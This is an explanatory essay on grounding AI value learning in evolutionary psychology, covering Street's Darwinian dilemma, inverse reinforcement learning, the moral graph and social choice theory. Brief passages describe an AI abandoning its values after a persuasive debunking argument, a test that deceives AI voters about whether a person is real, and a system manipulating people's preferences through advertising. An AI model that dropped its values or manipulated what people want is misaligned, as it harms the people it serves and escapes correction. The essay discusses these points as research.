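Nobody knows whether people's extrapolated wishes would converge. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* points out that without superhuman intelligence it is very hard to tell whether extrapolation has an end point, whether it has only one, and what it is. Suppose a resident believes that everyone deserves an equal chance and that the town should put its own people first, and then notices that these beliefs conflict. He can resolve the conflict by giving up either one, and his choice may depend on whether he meets the family before or after he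 hears a speech against them. An AI that acted only where everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed would avoid taking sides, but it might have no guidance on the questions that most divide the town.

The result may also depend on who is included at the start. Yudkowsky would start with living humans, which leaves out animals and people not yet born, except where living humans would come to care about them. The AI cannot ask the extrapolated people whom to include, because it needs a starting group before it can extrapolate. Dearnaley reports that Yudkowsky apparently considered the 2004 version obsolete almost as soon as he published it, but says that no replacement has won wide acceptance.

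### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Reflection has a deeper problem, because people can only judge their attitudes by using other attitudes, and evolution may have shaped those as well. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this into an argument against *realism*, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Its steps are roughly:

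1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which value judgements people make.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that it is related to them.
3. If it has nothing to do with them, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it is related to them, evolution must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
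5. So realism leads either to scepticism about most of our values or to bad science.

For the first step, Street lists judgements that people make almost everywhere, for example that we should help our families, return favours and punish or shun those who harm us. People could in principle believe the opposite, but creatures that attacked their young and rewarded their enemies would have left few descendants. She thinks selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping simple tendencies that later affected what people judged on reflection. Chimpanzees seem to share some of these tendencies. She admits the details are speculative.

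To explain the third step, Street imagines a sailor bound for Bermuda who lets the wind and tides carry his boat. He might arrive, but only by luck. An obvious objection is that reason can correct the course, as a compass would. Street answers that reasoning about values means testing some of them against others. If evolution has distorted them all, the values people use for the test are distorted too.

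The fourth step depends on a rival explanation. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, so more of those children survived. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. It also explains why people favour insiders. A realist who says that evolution made us sensitive to moral truth has to explain why it also gave us this bias.

If the argument succeeds, premise 3 cannot be defended by claiming that evolution gave people their drives because those drives point towards what is good.

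### Replies from realists and constructivists

Some moral realists argue that evolution tracked moral truth. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to this view are flawed. Even if he is right, evolution must have tracked moral truth only in part, because it also produced the bias against outsiders. The council would still need a way to tell the reliable drives from the unreliable ones.

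Others try to show that Street's argument adds nothing to a realist's worries. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if a normative claim is true and what follows if it is false. In outline, if pain is usually bad, evolution left people with a true belief about it, even though it made them dislike pain for other reasons. If pain is not usually bad, our values are badly wrong and scepticism is the right response. This reply is clever, but it does not establish which possibility is real, which is what the council wants to know.

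*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a third, common reply, that the argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. What we ought to believe would then depend on our attitudes, which many people find absurd. Street thinks her argument can be extended to reasons for belief, so she does not treat this as a refutation.

Her own solution is *constructivism*, the view that truths about value depend on people's attitudes. In the version she uses as an example, a judgement about a person's reasons is true if it would survive scrutiny in light of all that person's other value judgements. Evolution supplied the attitudes people start with, so it is no coincidence that their values suit survival. People can still be wrong, as the campaigner is if he would give up his hostility after thinking it through.

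But he might not give it up. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and in 2009 Street accepted that such a person would have reason to do so. Most people will find that hard to believe. Constructivism also does not justify premise 3, because it treats drives as a starting point for reflection, and reflection will lead people to reject some of them.

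### Debunking arguments and the AI itself

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what arguments like Street's mean for AI. In their example, a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief may still be true, but she has lost her justification for it. Evolution plays the part of the pill in debunking arguments, which are global if they apply to all our values and local if they apply only to some, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of favouring our own species.

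An evolutionary origin cannot by itself separate the good drives from the bad. Local arguments look like the standard the council needs, because they might remove revenge and keep empathy, but love for one's children also evolved. Dale and Saad describe an argument that traces contempt for animals to human tribalism, and warn that an AI trained to accept it might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

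Constructivism only partly protects moral beliefs from evolutionary debunking. If a resident would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong once she learned how the belief evolved, the evolutionary facts count against that belief even on a constructivist view. Debunking could also change whose wishes an AI should consider. If people want to exclude digital minds only because of a bias that evolved when their ancestors had no such minds to cooperate with, the case for excluding them is weaker.

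These arguments could also change what an AI pursues, even if they are unsound. A system that behaved well in training might later abandon its values after encountering a persuasive one. Removing the arguments from its training data would probably fail, because their premises are scattered through human writing and a capable system could work them out again. It might also notice the gap and conclude that somebody had hidden a good argument. Training it to accept every such argument would be worse. Dale and Saad therefore want systems to err towards changing their values too little, and to let people correct them. This is sensible, since a system that keeps a minor prejudice can improve later, but one that stops valuing human life may leave nobody to correct it.

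One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agree. In one proposed test, the members would read invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad arose for reasons unrelated to moral truth. They would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent it. The members would not know that the person is imaginary.

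If each of three members had an independent 10 per cent chance of being fooled, all three would be fooled in one case in a thousand (0.1³). But three copies of one model share most of their training, so an argument that fools one may well fool the others, and the risk could be close to one in ten. The method also suits only decisions where waiting is safe, as Dale and Saad accept, so it would work poorly for dispatching the town's ambulances.

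### Dearnaley's engineer

Dearnaley sets Hume's question aside. When he writes that an AI "should" do something, he usually means that humans tend, for evolutionary reasons, to judge that it should, or that customers will be happier if engineers build it that way. Scientists can investigate both claims, and engineers can use the findings without first answering Hume, just as a chair designer doesn't have to prove that people ought to sit comfortably.

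This avoids the fallacy, because the "ought" comes from a purpose that people already have. If the council wants a system that serves the residents, it has good reason to find out what they prefer. The approach works well for comfortable chairs and parks, which people still like after thinking about them.

It works less well when people's tastes harm them. Dearnaley uses the example of sugar, where he points to the restraints that most people already accept and then falls back on something like CEV. But people can accept some restraint without agreeing on how much is right. He suggests extrapolating people's wishes perhaps only "by a certain distance", and somebody has to choose that distance. A system that extrapolates a short distance might put warning labels on cakes, while one that extrapolates further might close the bakery because hypothetical, wiser residents would want it closed.

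Dearnaley advises people not to give AI systems moral weight, and calls doing so maladaptive. A reader replied that the suffering of a sentient being matters, whatever evolution favours. Contraception is also maladaptive, and few people would give it up for that reason. Dearnaley's better reason is that granting rights to powerful machines could lead to human extinction. This is a serious consideration because people do not want to die out, and it does not depend on evolutionary theory.

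### What a list of drives can still do

The council can rule out some plans without settling any of these disputes. If the system proposed to end disease by killing everyone, nearly all realists would reject the plan, and so would Dearnaley's engineer and constructivists who start from what people actually value. A list of drives helps to predict where they will agree. Because people everywhere fear death and love their children, a plan that kills them or takes their children away will almost certainly appal them.

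Even this check depends on the claim that the AI ought not to do what nearly everyone would reject on reflection. But that claim is much weaker than premise 3, and people with very different moral theories can accept it.

Agreement is a safer reason to forbid a plan than to permit one. Kim and colleagues recall that a Pennsylvania constitutional convention in the 1830s voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. A system that allowed whatever most people supported would have allowed this. Wrongly rejecting a plan usually just delays an improvement, although the delay could be deadly if the plan was for an urgent vaccine.

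Revenge and hostility to outsiders also belong on this list, as warnings. A system that accounts for how easily people turn against newcomers can predict that the campaign will gain support, and can alert the council early. It could also refuse to help anyone burn down the family's house, since almost everybody would condemn that. But it can't rely on such broad agreement if a third of the residents think shopkeepers may refuse to serve whomever they like. The council then has to decide whether to forbid those refusals.

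## Finding out what people value

To decide about those refusals, the council will want to know what its residents value. Its system needs this information about each resident every day. According to the first half of premise 4, designers, or the AI itself, can identify the drives by studying people. The system could watch what people do or ask them what they want. Watching seems more reliable, since people often say one thing and do another.

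### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to behave in ways that score highly under a *reward function*, a rule that scores what happens. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for doing this, which go back to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The results may help explain how people and animals learn, and they can help engineers build machines that do a task well. A goal is often shorter to describe than the behaviour it produces, and it still applies in new places. For example, a car that has learned that a driver keeps well away from cyclists can do the same anywhere, while one that has only copied the driver's steering on one road will steer badly on the next.

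The method has four steps:

1. The system records what a person does in each situation.
2. It assumes some link between what people want and what they do.
3. It looks for the reward function that best explains the record, given that link.
4. It acts on that reward function, including in new situations.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the link that researchers most often assume. People are *noisily rational*, which means that they usually choose what is better for them and sometimes slip:

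P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is zero, the choices are random, and if it is very large, the person almost always picks the best option.

Suppose a librarian chooses between cake and fruit at the café every afternoon, and takes cake on 80 days out of 100. He is four times as likely to take cake as fruit, so β times the difference in value must be ln 4, about 1.39. If the system assumes β is 1, it concludes that cake is worth 1.39 more to him than fruit, and it starts ordering cake for him.

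More observation can clear up some of these doubts. If he goes to the cake counter only to talk to the woman who works there, his behavior on her day off will show it. But more observation of this kind will not show that the system's assumption about β was wrong. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, when people do not choose as the method assumes, it still produces a definite reward function, but not necessarily the one they have.

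### Three explanations for a slice of cake

The librarian may love cake. He may also care more about his health and give in to temptation every afternoon. It is even possible, at least in logic, that he hates cake and systematically does the opposite of what he wants. With suitable numbers, all three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Explanation | Value of cake minus value of fruit | How he chooses | Days with cake |
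|---|---|---|---|
| He loves cake and chooses sensibly | +1.39 | Usually takes what he values more (β = 1) | 80 of 100 |
| He values his health but is weak-willed | −1 | The same, but temptation adds 2.39 to the pull of cake | 80 of 100 |
| He hates cake and defeats himself | −1.39 | Usually takes what he values less (β = −1) | 80 of 100 |

The system should bring someone cake if they love it, help them avoid it if they are weak-willed, and keep it away from them if they hate it.

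Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what he wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all his good sense, biases and weaknesses. His *policy* π is what he would do in every situation. An explanation fits if

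p(R) = π

Even if the system already knows a person's policy π perfectly, and so has nothing left to learn by watching, every possible reward function *R* fits some planner. This is because a planner can ignore *R* and produce π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function the person might have.

The possible harm is large because, whatever the system does next, its actions could fall short of the best available by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall, as measured by some reward function it cannot rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of Hume's problem, because the system is trying to infer what ought to happen from what a person does.

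### Why simpler explanations do not help

Most people would dismiss the self-defeating librarian as far-fetched. When theories fit the same data, scientists regularly prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor, and it seems natural to apply it here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. Given a program that reproduces the librarian's behaviour, three explanations need only a few more lines:

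- He wants nothing at all, and just acts as he does.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and always succeeds.
- He wants to avoid doing exactly what he does, and always fails.

A sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to include how strongly cake tempts him when he is tired, how far habit explains his order, and how much he underestimates the effect on his health. A system that chose the shortest explanation would therefore choose one of the silly ones. Even if somebody gave it the sensible explanation, that explanation would be only slightly shorter than its mirror image, which reverses both what he wants and how he pursues it.

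Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are among the shortest, provided that the programming language is reasonable. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, based on the great detail of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol, but they would have to know the explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either.

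Inverse reinforcement learning still works well where engineers can safely assume that people are good at what they are doing, as most drivers are at staying on the road. But the council cannot use it alone to find out which of the residents' habits are mistakes. For that, the system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. Nobody can derive these assumptions from the behaviour itself.

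### Judging which choices are mistakes

People make such assumptions about one another all the time. If the librarian finished his cake, sighed and pushed the plate away, a friend would probably conclude that he wished he had taken the fruit. Friends often agree on these judgements, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

The agreement has limits. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, and the participants disagreed about which choice was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

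Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more systematic assumption, *resource rationality*, which holds that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention, and that many of their apparent errors result from saving effort. Habits, for example, spare people the work of planning. A system that assumed this would give more weight to choices people make after careful thought than to hurried ones.

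This could help with the librarian. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let employees choose a snack a week in advance and then choose again just before eating it. People were more likely to pick something unhealthy the second time. If the librarian orders fruit for next week and cake for today, a system that relies on careful choices will infer that he values his health but gives in to temptation.

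That is probably right in most cases. But a woman who plans to work through every holiday, then goes to the beach and is glad she did, may understand herself better on the day than when she planned. Resource rationality is therefore one of the normative assumptions the theorem requires, and it needs a defense. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version in which biases make sense in the environments where humans evolved. They objected that it treats people's goals as roughly those of evolution, and that the use of contraception shows this is false.

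Another approach is to learn from examples how people's actions relate to what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats behavior as evidence of people's goals, without assuming that they pursue those goals as well as possible. A system can then learn from gestures, such as pointing at a shelf, that achieve nothing by themselves. But the method is supervised, so someone has to supply examples in which the goal is already known. If the person labeling the examples treats eating cake as always a lapse, the system will learn to do the same.

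The system also has to work out what people believe, since the librarian may think carrot cake is good for him. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its beliefs about the world. People also learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling human error assumed that a person's way of choosing stays the same, but a newcomer to the café may just be trying everything on the menu.

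### Starting with what mammals want

Sarma and Hay propose that inborn drives supply the missing assumption. Their AI would start with the emotional systems in Panksepp's list and refine that picture of what people value by watching them. Sarma and Hay expect the AI to need fewer examples, and so to do less harm while it learns.

One of their examples is a household robot that correctly works out that the family cat is nutritious but does not know that the family loves it. A robot that assumed from the start that mammals form attachments would have a reason to leave the cat alone before anyone corrected it. The same assumption could help the town's system understand why a widower still lays two places at the table, when it might otherwise conclude that he was expecting a guest.

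Sarma and Hay also hope to find shared values behind conflicting demands. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and the other wants Italian food because she likes noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both. Sarma and Hay suspect that a more intelligent system would find many such solutions that people miss.

This helps only partly with the librarian. Suppose the system starts by giving each of the three explanations for his behaviour a probability of one third. All three predict cake on 80 days out of 100, so by Bayes' rule the probabilities stay at one third however many afternoons it observes. Now suppose its starting probabilities take into account that mammals like energy-rich food, with 50 per cent for the cake lover, 49 per cent for the weak-willed man and 1 per cent for the man who hates cake. This usefully comes close to ruling out the least plausible explanation. But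 the other two stay at 50 and 49 per cent however much data it collects, because the weak-willed man likes sugar as much as the cake lover does. They differ in whether he would call eating the cake a mistake, and no list of inborn drives contains that information.

The assumption could even make matters worse. An appetite for sweet food is easier to find in other mammals than a resolution to eat less of it, so a system that relied too heavily on its starting model might dismiss the resolution as noise. Sarma and Hay can reply that the mammalian systems are only a beginning. They imagine an AI that starts from those systems and then works through all digitised literature and film. It would find people who regret what they eat and people who regret dieting, and would still need a way to decide which of them the librarian resembled. The later proposal by Sarma, Safron and Hay to break human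 values into parts also improves the starting model but leaves that decision unresolved.

### Answers that depend on the question

Asking the librarian whether he wishes he ate less cake would give good evidence of what he values, but people's answers also depend on how they are asked.

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. They told one group that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. They told the other group that 400 people would die under the first programme, and reworded the second to match. Only 22 per cent of that group chose the first programme, although the programmes were the same. A large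 replication project in 2014 found a shift in the same direction, but only about half as large. Nearly everyone who answered presumably wanted fewer deaths, so the council could not work out which of the two answers to follow just from knowing that people value survival.

The order of questions also matters. In an American survey from 1948, 36 per cent of people said the United States should admit communist reporters from other countries and let them report the news as they saw it. The figure rose to 73 per cent when the interviewer first asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. People seem to have remembered that they believed in treating both sides alike. In this case, the answer they gave after hearing the other question may be the better one, because it takes account of a principle they hold but had not thought of when asked only about communist reporters.

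Sometimes people may have no answer until someone asks the question. In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Dražen Prelec asked students whether they would pay a price based on the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those with the lowest offered $16. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only very weak effects, so the size of the first result is doubtful. Still, few students probably had a price for a keyboard in mind before they were asked.

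*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this a general objection to aligning AI with preferences. If people form preferences partly through their dealings with a system, the system is helping to create what it was meant to discover. It could then satisfy people by changing what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they really like it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides people when it leads them into situations where their actions serve their own preferences very badly. But to apply this test, the system must already know what people want.

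### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. A preference does not include the person's reasons for it. The librarian prefers his café to the one across the road. If his café closes for repairs, the system can't find a good replacement without his reason for going there, which could be the quiet, the coffee or the memory of his wife.

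In their model, people evaluate the options by concepts such as health, beauty or honesty, weigh these evaluations against one another as far as they can, and then decide. Preferences result from this process, so a system that learned only the preferences would often guess wrong in a new situation.

People sometimes cannot weigh their values against one another. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, yet not regard them as equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it has to score one option higher or score both the same. The reward functions engineers normally use have another limitation. They add up scores moment by moment, so they cannot easily represent the value of keeping a promise unless the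 description of each moment includes its history.

One proposed alternative to following people's preferences is to align each system with the norms of its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and to have the people it affects negotiate those norms. This fits how people already treat their doctors. A doctor does not prescribe antibiotics to every patient who wants them, and most patients would not want a doctor who did.

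The argument against treating preferences as the final aim is convincing, but preferences remain useful evidence because a good assistant still has to know whether the librarian would like cake or fruit. Drives are no better than preferences as a target, since they also leave out people's reasons. The librarian's drive for company does not explain why he would rather sit alone in this café than with strangers in the other one.

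### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's reasons directly. Names of values are too vague for this purpose. In Tzeng and Dignum's example, two people may both appeal to the good of the community when one defends a polluting factory because it provides jobs and the other opposes it because of the pollution. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly find the broad drives that psychologists list too vague to judge a model's behaviour by. They instead define a value by what people pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them for more than practical reasons.

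The participants were 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions for a chatbot: one about a Christian girl considering an abortion, one about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about how an AI should respond. If someone offered a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan protected, or when the person had lived by it. It used the answers to write a *values card*, which the participant could correct. Honesty, for example, could become a card about admitting the limits of one's evidence or a card about speaking from the heart.

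Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of them and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value's card to the new one's. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so an arrow counted for more if it came from a highly ranked card.

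The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair place, even when others had judged another value wiser. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started. On abortion, women with relevant experience most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people's judgements came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only votes.

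These results are encouraging for such divisive questions. People of different politics seem to have more in common when they describe what they pay attention to than when they exchange slogans. But the stories may have produced some of the agreement, because Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may partly have been judging how well GPT-4 wrote, a risk of bias the researchers acknowledge.

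Participants accepted cards from other people's questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3 per cent of the time compared with 38.2). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that many of the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any question. If the chatbot interviewed the man who wants the immigrant family gone, it might produce a card about looking after one's neighbours. Nearly everybody would endorse that card, which would hide the disagreement about whether the family may use the shops. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side must lose.

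The study covered one country and three questions, and did not include training a model on the graph. It therefore shows that people liked the process, but not whether a model trained on the results would behave better. In 2025, the three researchers joined Zhi-Xuan and others in *Full-Stack Alignment*, which calls for "thick models of value" that would separate lasting values from passing preferences and guide institutions as well as AI systems. That paper proposes a research programme and does not test the moral graph again.

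The argument of *Constructive Alignment* also applies to the interviews. Participants said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterward. The chatbot may have helped them either discover a value they already had or form a new one, and their satisfaction is compatible with both.

### Is there anything in the brain to find?

A system that could observe what happens in people's brains might not have to rely on what they do or say. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a card player with a strong hand who decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is even better. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same action, but anyone who could observe her reasoning would know what she wants, as long as they knew what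 each signal in her brain represented.

Neuroscientists have found brain signals that look promising. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in monkeys respond to how much the animal values the juice on offer, whichever juice it is. This is good evidence that brains compare options on something like a common scale. But such a signal would measure how much the librarian wants the cake in front of him, not whether he would defend eating it.

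Some AI safety researchers doubt that "human values" refers to any single thing in the brain. Reflexes, habits, moods, social pressure and considered beliefs all affect what people do, and no known part of the brain stores a list of values that controls the rest. Small changes in a situation can also affect behaviour more than the values people profess. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. As with the librarian, the hurried students' behaviour fits two explanations. They may have cared less about helping than they claimed, or the hurry may have kept them from noticing that the man needed help.

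Tzeng and Dignum hold that values are not innate and that culture and experience shape them. If so, a person's value of honesty may be mostly a concept learned from other people and from language, only loosely connected to any drive. An AI system might then learn more about that value from human writing than from the brains of other mammals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models already capture much of what such concepts mean, though they would not rely on the models alone.

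We may still be able to learn what people value, even though sceptics are probably right that the brain contains no list of values to copy. Similarly, a retired teacher can record a town's dialect well or badly, even though no speaker has a dictionary of it in their head. When two old men use a word differently, she has to decide whether one of them is making a mistake or the word has two meanings. The recordings don't settle this, but she can ask other speakers and explain her decision.

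A system that learned the librarian's values would be in the same position. It could record what he eats, what he says he wants when asked, or what he would call a mistake after thinking it over. All three records could be accurate and still lead the system to act differently about cake. The council has to choose which kind of record to use before the system can learn anything, and the librarian may want a different kind from the one his neighbours would choose for themselves.

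## Combining the values of many people

Even if the town's system knew exactly what the librarian and each of his neighbours valued, it would still have to run one clinic and one budget for all of them. According to the second half of premise 4, designers or the AI itself can combine the drives across people. Shared drives seem to make this easier, because people who fundamentally want the same things ought to be able to agree.

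### Spice, noodles and the last dose

Sarma and Hay are hopeful about this. Their example of the friends who settle on a Thai restaurant comes from a method called principled negotiation, which separates a person's *position* (Indian or Italian food) from the wish behind it (spice or noodles). The friends can agree on Thai food because their wishes are compatible even though their positions conflict. Sarma and Hay suggest that some conflicts between cultures may be similar.

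One resident of a town wants a car park on an empty field, and another wants a playground. If the first resident only wants an easier way to visit her mother in the care home next door, a bus stop would meet that need and leave room for the playground.

The restaurant works because the friends want different things, spice and noodles, that fit in one bowl. Suppose instead that the clinic has one dose of a medicine left, and two children need it equally. Each parent wants it for their own child, and if the system asks why, both say they love their child. They are in conflict because their drives are the same. Immanuel Kant joked about this kind of harmony in 1788, recalling that King Francis I of France said he wanted just what his brother Charles wanted, when both wanted Milan.

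Sarma and Hay could answer that a capable system might make more medicine, and ending shortages could be among the best things an AI did for the town. Until more medicine arrives, though, the doctor still has to choose which child to treat. She could toss a coin or treat the child who came first, but neither rule follows from the parents' drives. Producing more also wouldn't settle every conflict, since two divorced parents cannot both have their daughter living with them all week.

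### A majority against every drive

People who share the same drives can also rank them differently. Suppose the council can afford one project: a second ambulance (survival), a nursery (reproduction) or repairs to the old theatre (meaning). Three residents vote:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic | Ambulance | Nursery | Theatre |
| Young father | Nursery | Theatre | Ambulance |
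| Organist | Theatre | Ambulance | Nursery |

The ambulance beats the nursery by two votes to one, because the paramedic and the organist prefer it. The nursery beats the theatre by two to one, and the theatre beats the ambulance by two to one. So whichever project the council picks, a majority would prefer the same alternative. If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. For example, if the first vote is between the ambulance and the nursery, the theatre wins in the end.

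The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They are not very common. In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen collected studies of 265 real elections and found cycles in 25. Shared drives may make them rarer still, because cycles arise only when people rank the options in quite different ways. If nearly everyone in the town puts caring for family above status, as the surveys suggest, a vote between those two will cause no trouble. Cycles are more likely where residents disagree about what comes first.

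### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In work published in 1950 and 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do everything people would reasonably ask of it. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. The rule takes each person's ranking and produces a ranking for the group. Arrow's conditions are:

- *Any rankings allowed.* The rule works however people rank the options.
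- *A consistent result.* The group's ranking covers every option and contains no cycles.
- *Unanimity.* If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- *Independence.* The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator.* No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second because it can produce cycles, as the example of the three residents shows. A rule that gives points for each place in a person's ranking avoids cycles but fails the fourth condition.

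Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, notes that AI systems may escape Arrow's result because it relies on constraints that need not apply to them. One is that nobody can compare preferences between people. He also mentions the need to give voters a reason to vote honestly, though this belongs more to a related theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. A system with other ways of knowing what people want might not have to rely on honest votes.

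### Comparing how strongly people care

The rankings do not show that the young father likes the theatre almost as much as the nursery. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed what happens if a group uses such information. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between gambles, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

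W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The theorem does not fix the weights *a*. Suppose the three residents' utilities are as follows, and each person has a weight of 1:

| Resident | Ambulance | Nursery | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Young father | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Organist | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 19 |

There is no longer a cycle, and the theatre wins. But if the paramedic feels everything twice as strongly as the other two, her scores should be 20, 12 and 0. The ambulance then wins with 23, ahead of the nursery with 22. Her own choices would be the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which table is right.

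People do make rough comparisons of this kind, such as judging that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another. The system could use such judgements in clear cases. In close cases, the result would depend on a guess about the weights, and residents would have a reason to exaggerate. Adding up gains and losses also allows many small gains to outweigh a terrible loss, as they did when 1,000 residents each gained a little from expelling the immigrant family.

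### Minimums and private choices

The council could stop that by guaranteeing every resident a minimum before it adds anything up. Each person would get enough food and medical care, help raising children, and some free time for whatever gives their life meaning. The system would only have to check whether each person had enough, which is easier than measuring how much everyone cares. The family would keep its access to the shops and the school, whatever the totals were.

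Many people like this idea when they do not know how well off they will be. In experiments that Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer described in *Choosing Justice* (1992), small groups had to agree on a rule for distributing income before learning their own share. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income.

Minimums also create problems. One very ill patient might use up the clinic's whole budget without ever reaching the minimum for health, while everyone else waited. The council would then need a limit on what it spends on one person. A minimum for reproduction is also hard to define, since the council can pay for fertility treatment but cannot supply a willing partner. And the rule doesn't determine which child should get the last dose, because both are below the minimum and the clinic can raise only one of them above it.

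Another way to avoid combining values is to leave choices to individuals. The residents do not need to agree on which religion or breakfast is best. But they cannot choose individually whether the town has an ambulance, because it serves everyone or no one. Somebody also has to decide which choices are private. For example, a third of the residents think each shopkeeper should decide whether to serve the immigrant family, and the family disagrees.

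In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that even a little personal freedom can conflict with unanimous preferences. He imagined a prude, an admirer of D. H. Lawrence and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the admirer enjoy it. The admirer would most like the prude to read it, because it would do him good, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides what he reads, the admirer gets the book, yet both would have preferred the prude to have it. Most people will say that wishes about someone else's reading should not count, but then whoever combines people's wishes must first decide which ones count.

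### How training combines people's ratings

Developers who train a chatbot on many people's ratings are combining those people's preferences, even if they haven't thought about a voting rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually fits a single scoring model to everyone's comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the utility of a "mythical" user who best explains the comparisons, though this user may not resemble any actual rater.

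Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule this amounts to. They use *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but that the scoring model cannot see, such as the rater's income. They proved that with unlimited data, and pairs of answers drawn at random, the model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This is the average probability, over all the alternatives, that a rater prefers the answer:

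BC(a) = average over all b of P(a preferred to b)

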